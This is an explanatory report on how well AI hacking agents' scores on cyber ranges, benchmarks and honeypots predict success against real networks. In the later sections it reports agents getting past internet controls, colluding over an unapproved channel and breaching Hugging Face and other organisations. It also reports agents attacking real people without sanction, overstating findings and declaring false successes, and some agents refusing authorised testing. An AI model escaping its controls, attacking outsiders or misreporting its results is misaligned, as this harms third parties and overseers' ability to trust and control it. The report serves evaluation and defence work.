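Unreliable connections can also cause trouble for language models. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran two language-model tools on a 46-host network from a large cyber defence exercise. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model, and each had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours. The tools found machines, services and possible weaknesses, but neither moved from its first target to other machines.

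One of the tools, Cochise, never broke in. It dismissed an exploit that might have worked, without trying it, because of a version number. The other, OpenHands, broke into a machine in every run but lost its connection eight times in total. Each time, it repeated the exploit and resumed exploring, whereas Tung and colleagues would expect a skilled human tester to secure a stable connection before continuing. NASimEmu's agent had also responded to failures by repeating its actions, which was enough on its small network.

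OpenHands wouldn't have had this problem in a simulator with perfect connections, and might have scored higher there. Tung and colleagues didn't test it in one, so the size of the effect is unknown. Newer models may also handle dropped connections better. The runs ended because of infrastructure faults, and the tools might have got further with more time.

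## Cyber ranges built from working machines

The 46-host network that Cochise and OpenHands failed to cross is a cyber range, so working software produced every reply they received. A cyber range therefore avoids most of the output errors found in simulated hosts, including contradictory replies and invented successes.

But a genuine reply from a machine in a range may differ from the reply a particular company's machine would give. The range's designers choose which machines to include, how to connect and protect them, whether anyone watches the network, and where the agent starts.

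Two of AISI's ranges, both running real software, show how much these choices matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones but has failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Its designers planted a chain of weaknesses for an attacker to find, and its defences are weak. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

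Evaluators who plant a route know its steps in advance and can count how many an agent completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. But a network with a planted route is certain to contain a complete way in, so an agent would probably do worse against a company that has looked for such weaknesses and removed them.

Scores on The Last Ones rose quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's results. The Decoder describes a later comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full attack, which leaves little room to measure more capable models.

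In that comparison, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind the best closed ones on the ranges. The gap was smaller on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. AISI treats the range figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. A failure on a range is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack hacking skill or lose track of a long plan.

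### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

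The fictional company's network has three Active Directory forests, for its corporate, management and research systems. Each forest has its own accounts and administrators, so controlling one doesn't automatically give an attacker the others. Help Net Security lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks suspicious programs.

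Each agent started on its own attack machine, connected to the network but without an account on it. Its goal was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the research domain's main administrator account. This is a good test of success because an evaluator can compare the agent's answer with the true hash instead of trusting the agent's report. AISI told the agents the goal but gave them no advice on how to reach it.

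| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines reported this as the model's time, rounded to five hours. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, and counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate to 92%. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this range.

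The success rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, although GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than 40% of the time and money that the other model did. An evaluator who wants to track further progress would have to compare time and cost or build a harder range.

The Astra models also behaved in ways that AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent has less reason to do original research when a range has a planted route, so an evaluator who used only such ranges might never have discovered that the models could do it.

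AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models were clearly better than AISI expected, but its prediction was about the network it thought it had built, and the agents attacked a slightly easier one.

### An unplanned way in

A misconfigured router in the range let the agents make connections from their attack machine appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's external hosts.

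AISI's own review missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The article also relays a summary saying that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal when it reviewed the design. Both can be true, because a design review can't catch a router that someone later misconfigures.

The measured rate overestimates how often the agents would succeed in attacking a company from the internet, because they could skip a stage at which some runs might have failed. The results don't separate that stage from the rest of the attack, so they don't show how many runs would have failed there.

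In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing the starting point as "assumed compromise". This is security testers' term for exercises that begin after the attacker has got in, often with control of an ordinary employee's machine or account. The Astra agents had no account, which made their task harder than usual. But they could reach domain controllers, the servers that manage a domain's accounts, and other services that a well-designed network might shield from much of the company. So the result could be too high or too low even as an estimate of what happens after a break-in.

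One accidental flaw is a poor guide to success on networks that have different flaws, or none as useful. The error is arguably realistic, though, because companies misconfigure routers too, and these specialists made the mistake while trying to build a secure network.

AISI plans to strengthen the range's network isolation and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. An evaluator could then multiply the two success rates. If an agent gets in from outside in 30% of attempts, and reaches the goal in 90% of attempts that begin inside, its overall success rate should be 27%. This works only if the inside start resembles the position that agents reach by themselves. An agent that has just broken into an isolated web server may be much worse placed than one that starts on an employee's laptop.

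### Protections that were off or out of date

AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps passwords and similar secrets in a part of memory that the rest of the system can't read. Without it, an attacker who controls one machine has a better chance of finding credentials for the next.

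The measured rate is therefore probably too high for companies that use Credential Guard, though the agents might have found another way. For companies that don't use it, leaving it off is accurate. The problem comes from how the range was built, and shows that a virtual machine running real Windows can still differ from a physical one.

The range's security patches also dated from before September 2026, so its software was at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. This probably raised the success rate, but perhaps not by much. A missing patch helps an agent only if the agent already knows about the flaw or discovers it during the run, and AISI kept the internet off, so the agents couldn't look up the latest fixes. They also couldn't download tools or documentation, so success would have been less likely.

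### Nobody watching the network

The lack of a security team probably matters more than any missing patch. Endpoint protection ran automatically on Zero Energy, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to an intrusion. The agents could work as long as they needed, and the median runs took 15 and 43 hours.

Suppose a security team has the same chance, p, of finding and expelling the agent in every hour of the attack. An agent that needs h hours then finishes with probability (1 − p)^h, so a slower agent is less likely to finish. The table applies this formula to the Zero Energy times, with invented values of p.

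| Chance of expulsion per hour | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra, median (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |

Two models that both score 100% on an undefended range could therefore do very differently against a company with a security team. If the team had a 5% chance of expelling the attacker each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would succeed about four times as often as a 42.6-hour one.

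A constant hourly risk is a crude assumption. An agent may produce most of its detectable activity in the first hour, while it explores the network, and an agent that knows about the defenders might act more stealthily but take longer. Faster hardware would also shorten the attack without making the model more skilful.

Defenders also vary, and the automated ones that Nyberg and colleagues tested sometimes scored worse than doing nothing. Adding an active defender to a range could therefore change an attacker's success rate a lot or hardly at all. To measure the change, an evaluator has to run the same agent on the same range, from the same starting position, with and without the defender. AISI did not make this comparison on Zero Energy, which it ran only without a security team.

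### What an ordinary company has

Zero Energy has no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers and cloud-based security tools. A company that manages its accounts in the cloud may keep nothing as valuable as the administrator's hash on its own servers, and its provider may notice strange logins. But cloud systems also have misconfigurations, like those that agents found on AISI's own research platform. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about cloud networks, and could overstate or understate how well agents would do against them.

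The range also has no real users, who can help an intruder or report one. Their reports protect a company only if somebody acts on them, so users at a company without a security team probably help an intruder more than they hinder one. The measured rate is probably too low for such a company.

Leaving out legacy systems probably has the same effect. Old servers that no longer receive updates are often the easiest machines to break into, so the NCSC advises organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. The range is also small, so the agents had fewer machines to search but fewer weaknesses to find.

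The goal was only to recover the hash. A criminal would still have to steal the company's research, or encrypt it and demand a ransom. The measured rate therefore somewhat overestimates success at the whole crime, though an administrator's account makes the remaining steps much easier.

AISI also says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The Astra models' success rates are already 100%, but these changes might raise GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was zero under AISI's conditions.

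### A floor on ability

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". A successful run shows that a model can do at least that much in those conditions, and it might do more with better tools. But 100% can still be too high an estimate of the success rate against a defended company, because that rate also depends on what the company does to stop the model.

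If better software halved GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, to 7.7 hours, its success rate against a security team with a 5% chance of expelling it each hour would rise from 45% to 67%. The model would be more capable than AISI's test showed, but would still succeed less often than it did on the range.

The runs set a floor only on what the models can do from the position that the router error gave them, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. They don't set one on what the models can do from outside the network, or on what a customer could get the public version to do. AISI also believes the models can do more than it reported, because their behaviour was so new. That judgement is reasonable, but the runs didn't test it.

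These conditions matter when a company uses the result to classify a model. OpenAI counts a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can, without human help, either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

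Zero Energy is closer to the second description, since the agents received only a goal and devised new techniques. Whether they attacked "from start to finish" is debatable, because the router error let them skip the entry stage. The network was also only partly hardened, since it had no security team.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but said it doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own. According to Diario TI, he also warned that such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time.

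Haigh's estimate combines the range result with something a range can't provide, the NCSC's knowledge of how real organisations protect themselves. If many companies are less secure than Zero Energy and have nobody watching at night, the result may apply to them fairly well, even if it is much too high for a company with a good security team.

### AgentCyberRange

Zero Energy is a single network, so its result could depend on that network's peculiarities. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses many targets, and its set-ups are published. One part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, including WordPress and the forum software phpBB. Of these, 18 were previously undisclosed, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers planted the other 36. The second part has eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts from one entry point and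 tries to take over the rest.

The table gives average success over three attempts when the agent started with only an address. Each model ran in a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | Web vulnerabilities | Tasks inside networks | Mean time on network tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 85 min |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 92 min |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 90 min |
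| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 81 min |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 111 min |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 104 min |

These models are older than the two Astras, so their low scores aren't evidence that AgentCyberRange is harder than Zero Energy. Liu and colleagues also allowed less time, stopping every task after two hours and capping the network tasks at 500 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so all 12 of its successes would have been failures under a two-hour limit.

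The 120-minute limit probably affected some of the scores in the table. GLM 5.1's runs averaged 111 minutes, which suggests that many of them ended because time ran out. A slow connection to a model's provider could then lower the model's score regardless of its skill.

Much of the difficulty was in finding the vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web vulnerabilities that took two interactions with the application to reach, but only 11% of those that took six. Telling the agents which addresses were vulnerable raised success by up to 21.8 percentage points. Documentation had made little difference on Honeyval's much smaller applications, so tests on small applications can miss a weakness in agents that matters a great deal on large ones.

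The networks pose a similar problem because only 43 of their 156 machines belong to an attack route, and the other 113 are decoys. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one failed attack, they broke into a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the credentials that led to the next machine. A range without decoys would hide this failing and overstate how often agents would succeed in a large network.

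The scoring rules can also count successful attacks as failures. For web attacks, a program checks first that the exploit had a real effect, such as retrieving a random string from the database, and then that the agent attacked one of the listed vulnerabilities. The agents received no credit for finding real flaws that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation tool ComfyUI. Zero Energy avoids this problem because it accepts any method of obtaining the hash.

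Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to attack. Excluding them is sensible for measuring what the model can do when it does not refuse, but the resulting score overestimates how often a user would get a successful attack from it.

Some of the networks include defences. Antivirus software blocks common attack files, some machines restart periodically, and in selected ranges an AI agent plays a defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. Antivirus software alone didn't always stop the attackers, which sometimes regained access by altering a blocked file. The attackers also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which would not have counted against them on The Last Ones.

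Comparing the networks with a defender to the networks without one wouldn't show how much the defender lowers success, because the networks also differ in layout and required techniques. GPT-5.5 took over nearly all of some networks and barely got past the entry point in others, so differences in layout could easily hide the defender's effect.

### Resetting the range

Another disadvantage of a working machine, compared with a simulated one, is that it keeps the changes an attacker makes. An agent may create an account, open a connection between two parts of the network, or leave a file of passwords behind. If the next agent finds any of these, it faces an easier target. An earlier attack may also make the target harder, by crashing a service or locking an account that the next agent needs.

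Even one useful trace can distort a series of runs. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on a fresh range, but its first success leaves behind a password that lets every later run succeed. The chance that run k succeeds is then 1 − 0.8^k. The expected number of successes in ten runs is 6.4, so the evaluator would report a success rate of about 64% for an agent whose true rate is 20%. Extra runs would make the error worse, and the usual confidence interval would be misleading because it assumes the runs are independent.

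Liu and colleagues guard against this by giving each trial its own copy of the target and clearing its state afterwards. The agent's state needs clearing too. ARTEX, for example, would have carried its database of earlier findings over to a fresh copy of the target. An evaluator can check for leftovers by comparing early runs with late ones. If both the range and the agent start afresh each time, later runs shouldn't succeed more often.

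## What happens on real systems

Because of the risks, there have been only a handful of authorised tests of hacking agents on systems that people depend on. The rest of the evidence comes from accidents, crimes and honeypots.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared agents with people on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were accessible only through a private connection. Ten security professionals received $2,000 each to look for weaknesses, using accounts with a student's permissions. The agents and the professionals worked from the same kind of attack machine.

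The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. It has a supervising model that assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first 10, to match the time the professionals had.

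Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. Participants lost points if they only confirmed a weakness without exploiting it. The last column of the table shows how well the same agents did on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, if Lin and colleagues report it.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score | Success on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
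| Ten professionals, average | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five.

The Cybench column matters most for the validity of test targets, because the Cybench results gave evaluators no reason to expect what happened on the university network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent did about equally well on Cybench, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. ARTEMIS can keep track of many leads for hours, an advantage that a short challenge on one machine hardly tests. CyAgent declared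 itself finished in just under two hours, and Codex did so in under 20 minutes.

Of CyAgent's two models, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly worse on the network. With one run each, the reversal could easily be chance.

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA but never refused, so those two agents' results are poor evidence about what the models could do.

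Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network had, so none of these scores is a success rate. The professionals found 49 different weaknesses, most of which were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that many more remained. The researchers could tell that the agent had missed a weakness only if somebody else had found it, whereas an evaluator using a range with planted flaws can list everything the agent missed.

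### Wrong conclusions from genuine replies

The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 findings, of which six were false and one was a duplicate. The professionals submitted 71, with one false finding and one duplicate.

In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that a default password had worked, because the server's reply carried the web's standard code for success. The server had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again and known at once that the password had failed. The server was real and its reply was accurate, so a more realistic simulation would not have prevented this mistake. An evaluator who scores an agent's own reports risks counting false successes on real systems as well as on decoys.

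ARTEMIS also did badly with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave them control of Windows machines. ARTEMIS found the same product but missed the serious problem and reported only minor misconfigurations. The professionals gave up on an old management server because modern browsers refused to open its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. The mix of interfaces on a range could therefore raise or lower an agent's score, although newer models may handle graphical ones better.

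Lin and colleagues then chose four weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints of varying detail. With hints, it found each weakness at least once. ARTEMIS apparently could exploit these weaknesses but had trouble noticing them. Agents on AgentCyberRange similarly did better when they knew which addresses were vulnerable.

The network was live, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so a real intruder might have achieved less. But a professional test usually lasts one or two weeks, and ten hours may have been too short to show what either side could do. The models also date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

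### Flaws that the designers didn't know about

AISI's engineers spent two weeks searching the staging copy of their research platform for misconfigurations. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data or credentials. They used models to review the source code, to attack the copy as autonomous agents, and to assist a security researcher who approved every action.

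Both the autonomous agents and the researcher working with a model found a route from an ordinary account to other users' data. The route took five steps and needed no action by the victims. One model found it for less than £150. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is a real example of the "absent weaknesses" problem. A range built from the engineers' understanding of the platform would have lacked this route, so the same agent might have failed on the range but succeeded on the platform.

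Reviewing the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also the largest number of inaccurate ones. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported, or couldn't be exploited because code the model hadn't checked protected against them. The institute's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time, although it was the easiest to set up.

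The exercise also tested the platform's monitoring. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system detected repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI does not describe anyone trying to expel the agents, so it isn't clear whether they would have finished the route if a security team had tried to stop them. It also doesn't give the number of failed attempts, which an evaluator would need to calculate a success rate.

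### Real software in a laboratory

FrontierCyber, a test suite from the AI security company Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The agent receives a goal that the evaluators can verify, but nobody plants a flaw or a route for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on this suite and two others: CyScenarioBench, which has ten staged operations with many steps, and the Atomic Challenges, which are 22 narrower tasks.

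| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. This is good evidence that its skill extends beyond targets made for testing, because nobody had planted the flaws.

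Astra scored 59% on staged operations and 38% on real software, but the difference of 21 percentage points doesn't measure the transfer gap, because the two suites contain different problems. An agent can be good at finding an unknown flaw in a database and bad at carrying out a long operation, or the reverse, so the scores would differ even if every target were equally realistic.

Some FrontierCyber challenges may also be impossible, because the product may have no flaw that leads to the goal. By contrast, at least nine of the ten staged operations are solvable, since Astra succeeded at least once on each of nine.

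Irregular also scores the two benchmarks differently, giving an average success rate for CyScenarioBench but the number of challenges solved for FrontierCyber. If it had counted the operations that Astra completed at least once, the CyScenarioBench score would have been 90% and the apparent gap 52 points. The FrontierCyber total also depends on the mix of difficulty levels, and adding more Elite challenges would have lowered it without any change in the model. Irregular assigned the levels by predicting the difficulty, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium.

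To measure the gap, an evaluator would have to test the AI on a staged version and a real installation of the same product, with the same goal, budget and rule for success.

FrontierCyber's installations are not quite real systems either, because nobody uses or defends them. For the browser challenge, Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally confines a web page's code. In an ordinary browser, Astra's exploit would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox, so the result would be a false success if it were counted as a complete break-in.

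Evasion and Elite are the only rows in which Astra hardly improved. If avoiding detection is the harder part of attacking a well-guarded company, Astra's success against such companies may have risen much less than its score on undefended software. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, although it had succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy.

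### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, agents under test attacked real organisations without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal cyber evaluations got past the controls separating them from the internet. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed other organisations' systems.

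OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The breach is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could have made the public models do.

Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

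AISI had its own incident later that month, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's account in a blog post, *Incident Report* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July, agents made 122 attempts at two of AISI's cyber challenges. The institute found 19 instances in which they took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. In the most serious case, a person noticed and gave a public warning.

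AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Willison finds it unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets under those conditions. Most of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI isn't sure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people, so evaluation awareness may have played a part.

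### Why incidents don't give a success rate

The Hugging Face breach is enough on its own to prove that some of the skills agents use in tests also work on some real systems. Hugging Face was running a business and had not set up its network to give the agents a way in.

A success rate also requires a count of attempts, and it isn't clear what counts as one. About 700 agents contributed to the attack and shared what they learned. That could be one successful attempt, 700 attempts with one success, or something in between. The agents may also have considered other organisations and given up without leaving much trace.

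The investigators could not have settled this question for the whole summer. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, also notes that OpenAI set this period. The investigators' count would therefore leave out any failed attack in June.

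AISI gives a total of 122 attempts, but these were at its own challenges, not at outside targets. The 19 incidents equal 16% of that total, but the share of runs that went astray would be lower if one run produced several incidents. Zero successes in 19 independent attacks on similar targets would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. That limit doesn't apply here, because the agents chose the targets themselves, at least once by mistake, and some of the actions may have been parts of the same attack.

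Selective disclosure can distort the apparent success rate even more. Suppose agents make 2,000 unauthorised attacks and 100 of them succeed, a rate of 5%. A break-in usually leaves damage that somebody investigates, so 90% of the successes become public. Only 5% of the failures do, because most victims never notice them. The public then hears about 90 successes and 95 failures, so nearly half of all attacks appear to succeed.

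AISI published a set of failures, so the bias toward publishing successes does not always apply. But nobody can correct for it without knowing what share of successes and failures became public.

Even a complete count would be of limited use to a company that wants to know how often an agent would succeed against it, because an agent that is free to choose its targets will probably pick ones that look weak.

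### Attacks by criminals and spies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is unusual because it gives a rough number of targets. Anthropic believes that a group working for the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into "a small number" of them. If that means three to six, the success rate was about 10–20%.

That would be the success rate of people working with a model, because human operators chose the organisations and made some of the important decisions. The rate also comes from a single campaign that Anthropic noticed on its service. A group with different targets or more skilled operators could have had quite different results.

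Claude also overstated its findings. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims before using them, just as the IT staff had to check ARTEMIS's.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of real attacks in which people used AI and sorts them by technique. An evaluator could use this map to check whether a range covers what attackers do. How often attackers use a technique doesn't show how often it works, because they may constantly use one that rarely succeeds.

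### Counting AI agents with honeypots

A honeypot's owner can record failed attacks as well as successful ones, so honeypots might supply the missing count. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research tried to find out how many attackers on the open internet are AI agents. In 2024, they set up a modified version of Cowrie on ten internet addresses. In text planted there, they asked any language model reading it to do something unrelated to the attack.

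The researchers assumed that ordinary attack scripts would fail this test because scripts can't understand a request. A person could understand the request and follow it, so the researchers also measured response time. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the text and type an answer.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. Even the eight are uncertain. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a slightly earlier account of the project, lists seven that had passed only the first test and one that had passed both. In one of the slower sessions, the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person.

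By December 2025, the website for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. The second half of the traffic added only six of the 14. The 14 are sessions, not separate attackers. They came from seven addresses, and three of those addresses accounted for ten of the sessions.

The total has the same problem on a larger scale. One address made 156,368 attempts, so a single busy script can heavily skew the figures. "One in a million" is the share of traffic, and the share of attackers who use AI agents could be much higher.

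Models became far better at hacking during 2025, but the rate of possible agents in the honeypot's traffic didn't rise. It was about 1.0 per million attempts in the earlier traffic and 0.7 in the later traffic, a difference that could easily be chance. A measure of ability should have risen, so the honeypot is instead measuring how many people send agents to attack random servers and how many of those agents can be recognized as agents.

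Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their honeypot would miss a skilled attacker who wants one company's secrets, because such an attacker has no reason to visit a random server. The honeypot also covered only one kind of service, SSH, and an agent that reached it would have found nothing worth stealing. An agent's failure there would not be evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

The number of agents a honeypot detects is roughly the number that visit multiplied by the share it recognises. Eight detections mean about 80 visits if it recognises one agent in ten, or about 800 if it recognises one in a hundred. Nobody knows this share for real attackers, and it may have changed as models improved.

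A laboratory test in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) suggests how honeypots could miss AI agents. The researchers asked agents running five recent models to attack a decoy containing a published request for the model's name. In 30 runs, every agent recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it, and none gave its model's true name. But agents still responded 27 times, with empty messages or false names. A honeypot that counts only honest answers would have missed all of them, while one that counts any response, as Palisade's first test does, could have caught some.

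Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that identify a model in other ways, and recorded attacks by real agents in a small trial on the internet. They describe the findings as sparse and give no total. One attacker appeared to be running DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the models they had prepared for.

*OllamaDrama* (2026) reports larger numbers, from decoys that imitate Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Over 84 days, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. These counts don't measure AI hacking ability, because they record attacks on AI services, which a simple script can carry out as easily as an AI agent can.

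Victims of real attacks also often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in many incidents, so such assistance is probably more common than any security company can prove. Sophos sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason for some caution about this claim. But in one case where it could show that the attackers had used AI, it had examined a device on which they had left their tools. Pasquini and colleagues mention a similar campaign, in which investigators identified the model and the agent software only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the logs.

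## How evaluators bound the error

Attacks on real systems provide almost no success rates to compare a test score with, so an evaluator has to estimate the score's error in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy leave three separate uncertainties:

- **Chance across runs.** Another 12 runs on Zero Energy might not all succeed.
- **Choice of environment.** The model might do worse on another range that AISI could have built instead.
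- **The transfer gap.** It might do worse, or better, on the real networks that such ranges stand for.

Published error bars usually cover only chance across runs.

### Chance across runs

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed success rate, q. For n runs, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). After 12 successes in 12 runs, q is 1 and the standard error is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 12 runs can't prove that the model never fails.

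The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate, r, instead of from the observed one. It includes every r that satisfies

|q − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

When q = 1, squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − r gives 1 − r ≤ 3.84r/n, so r is at least n/(n + 3.84). For 12 runs that is 12/15.84, or about 76%. If a model fails all 12 runs, the upper limit is 24% by the same reasoning. The more conservative Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower limit of about 74% for 12 successes in 12 runs.

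*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which did well even on small samples.

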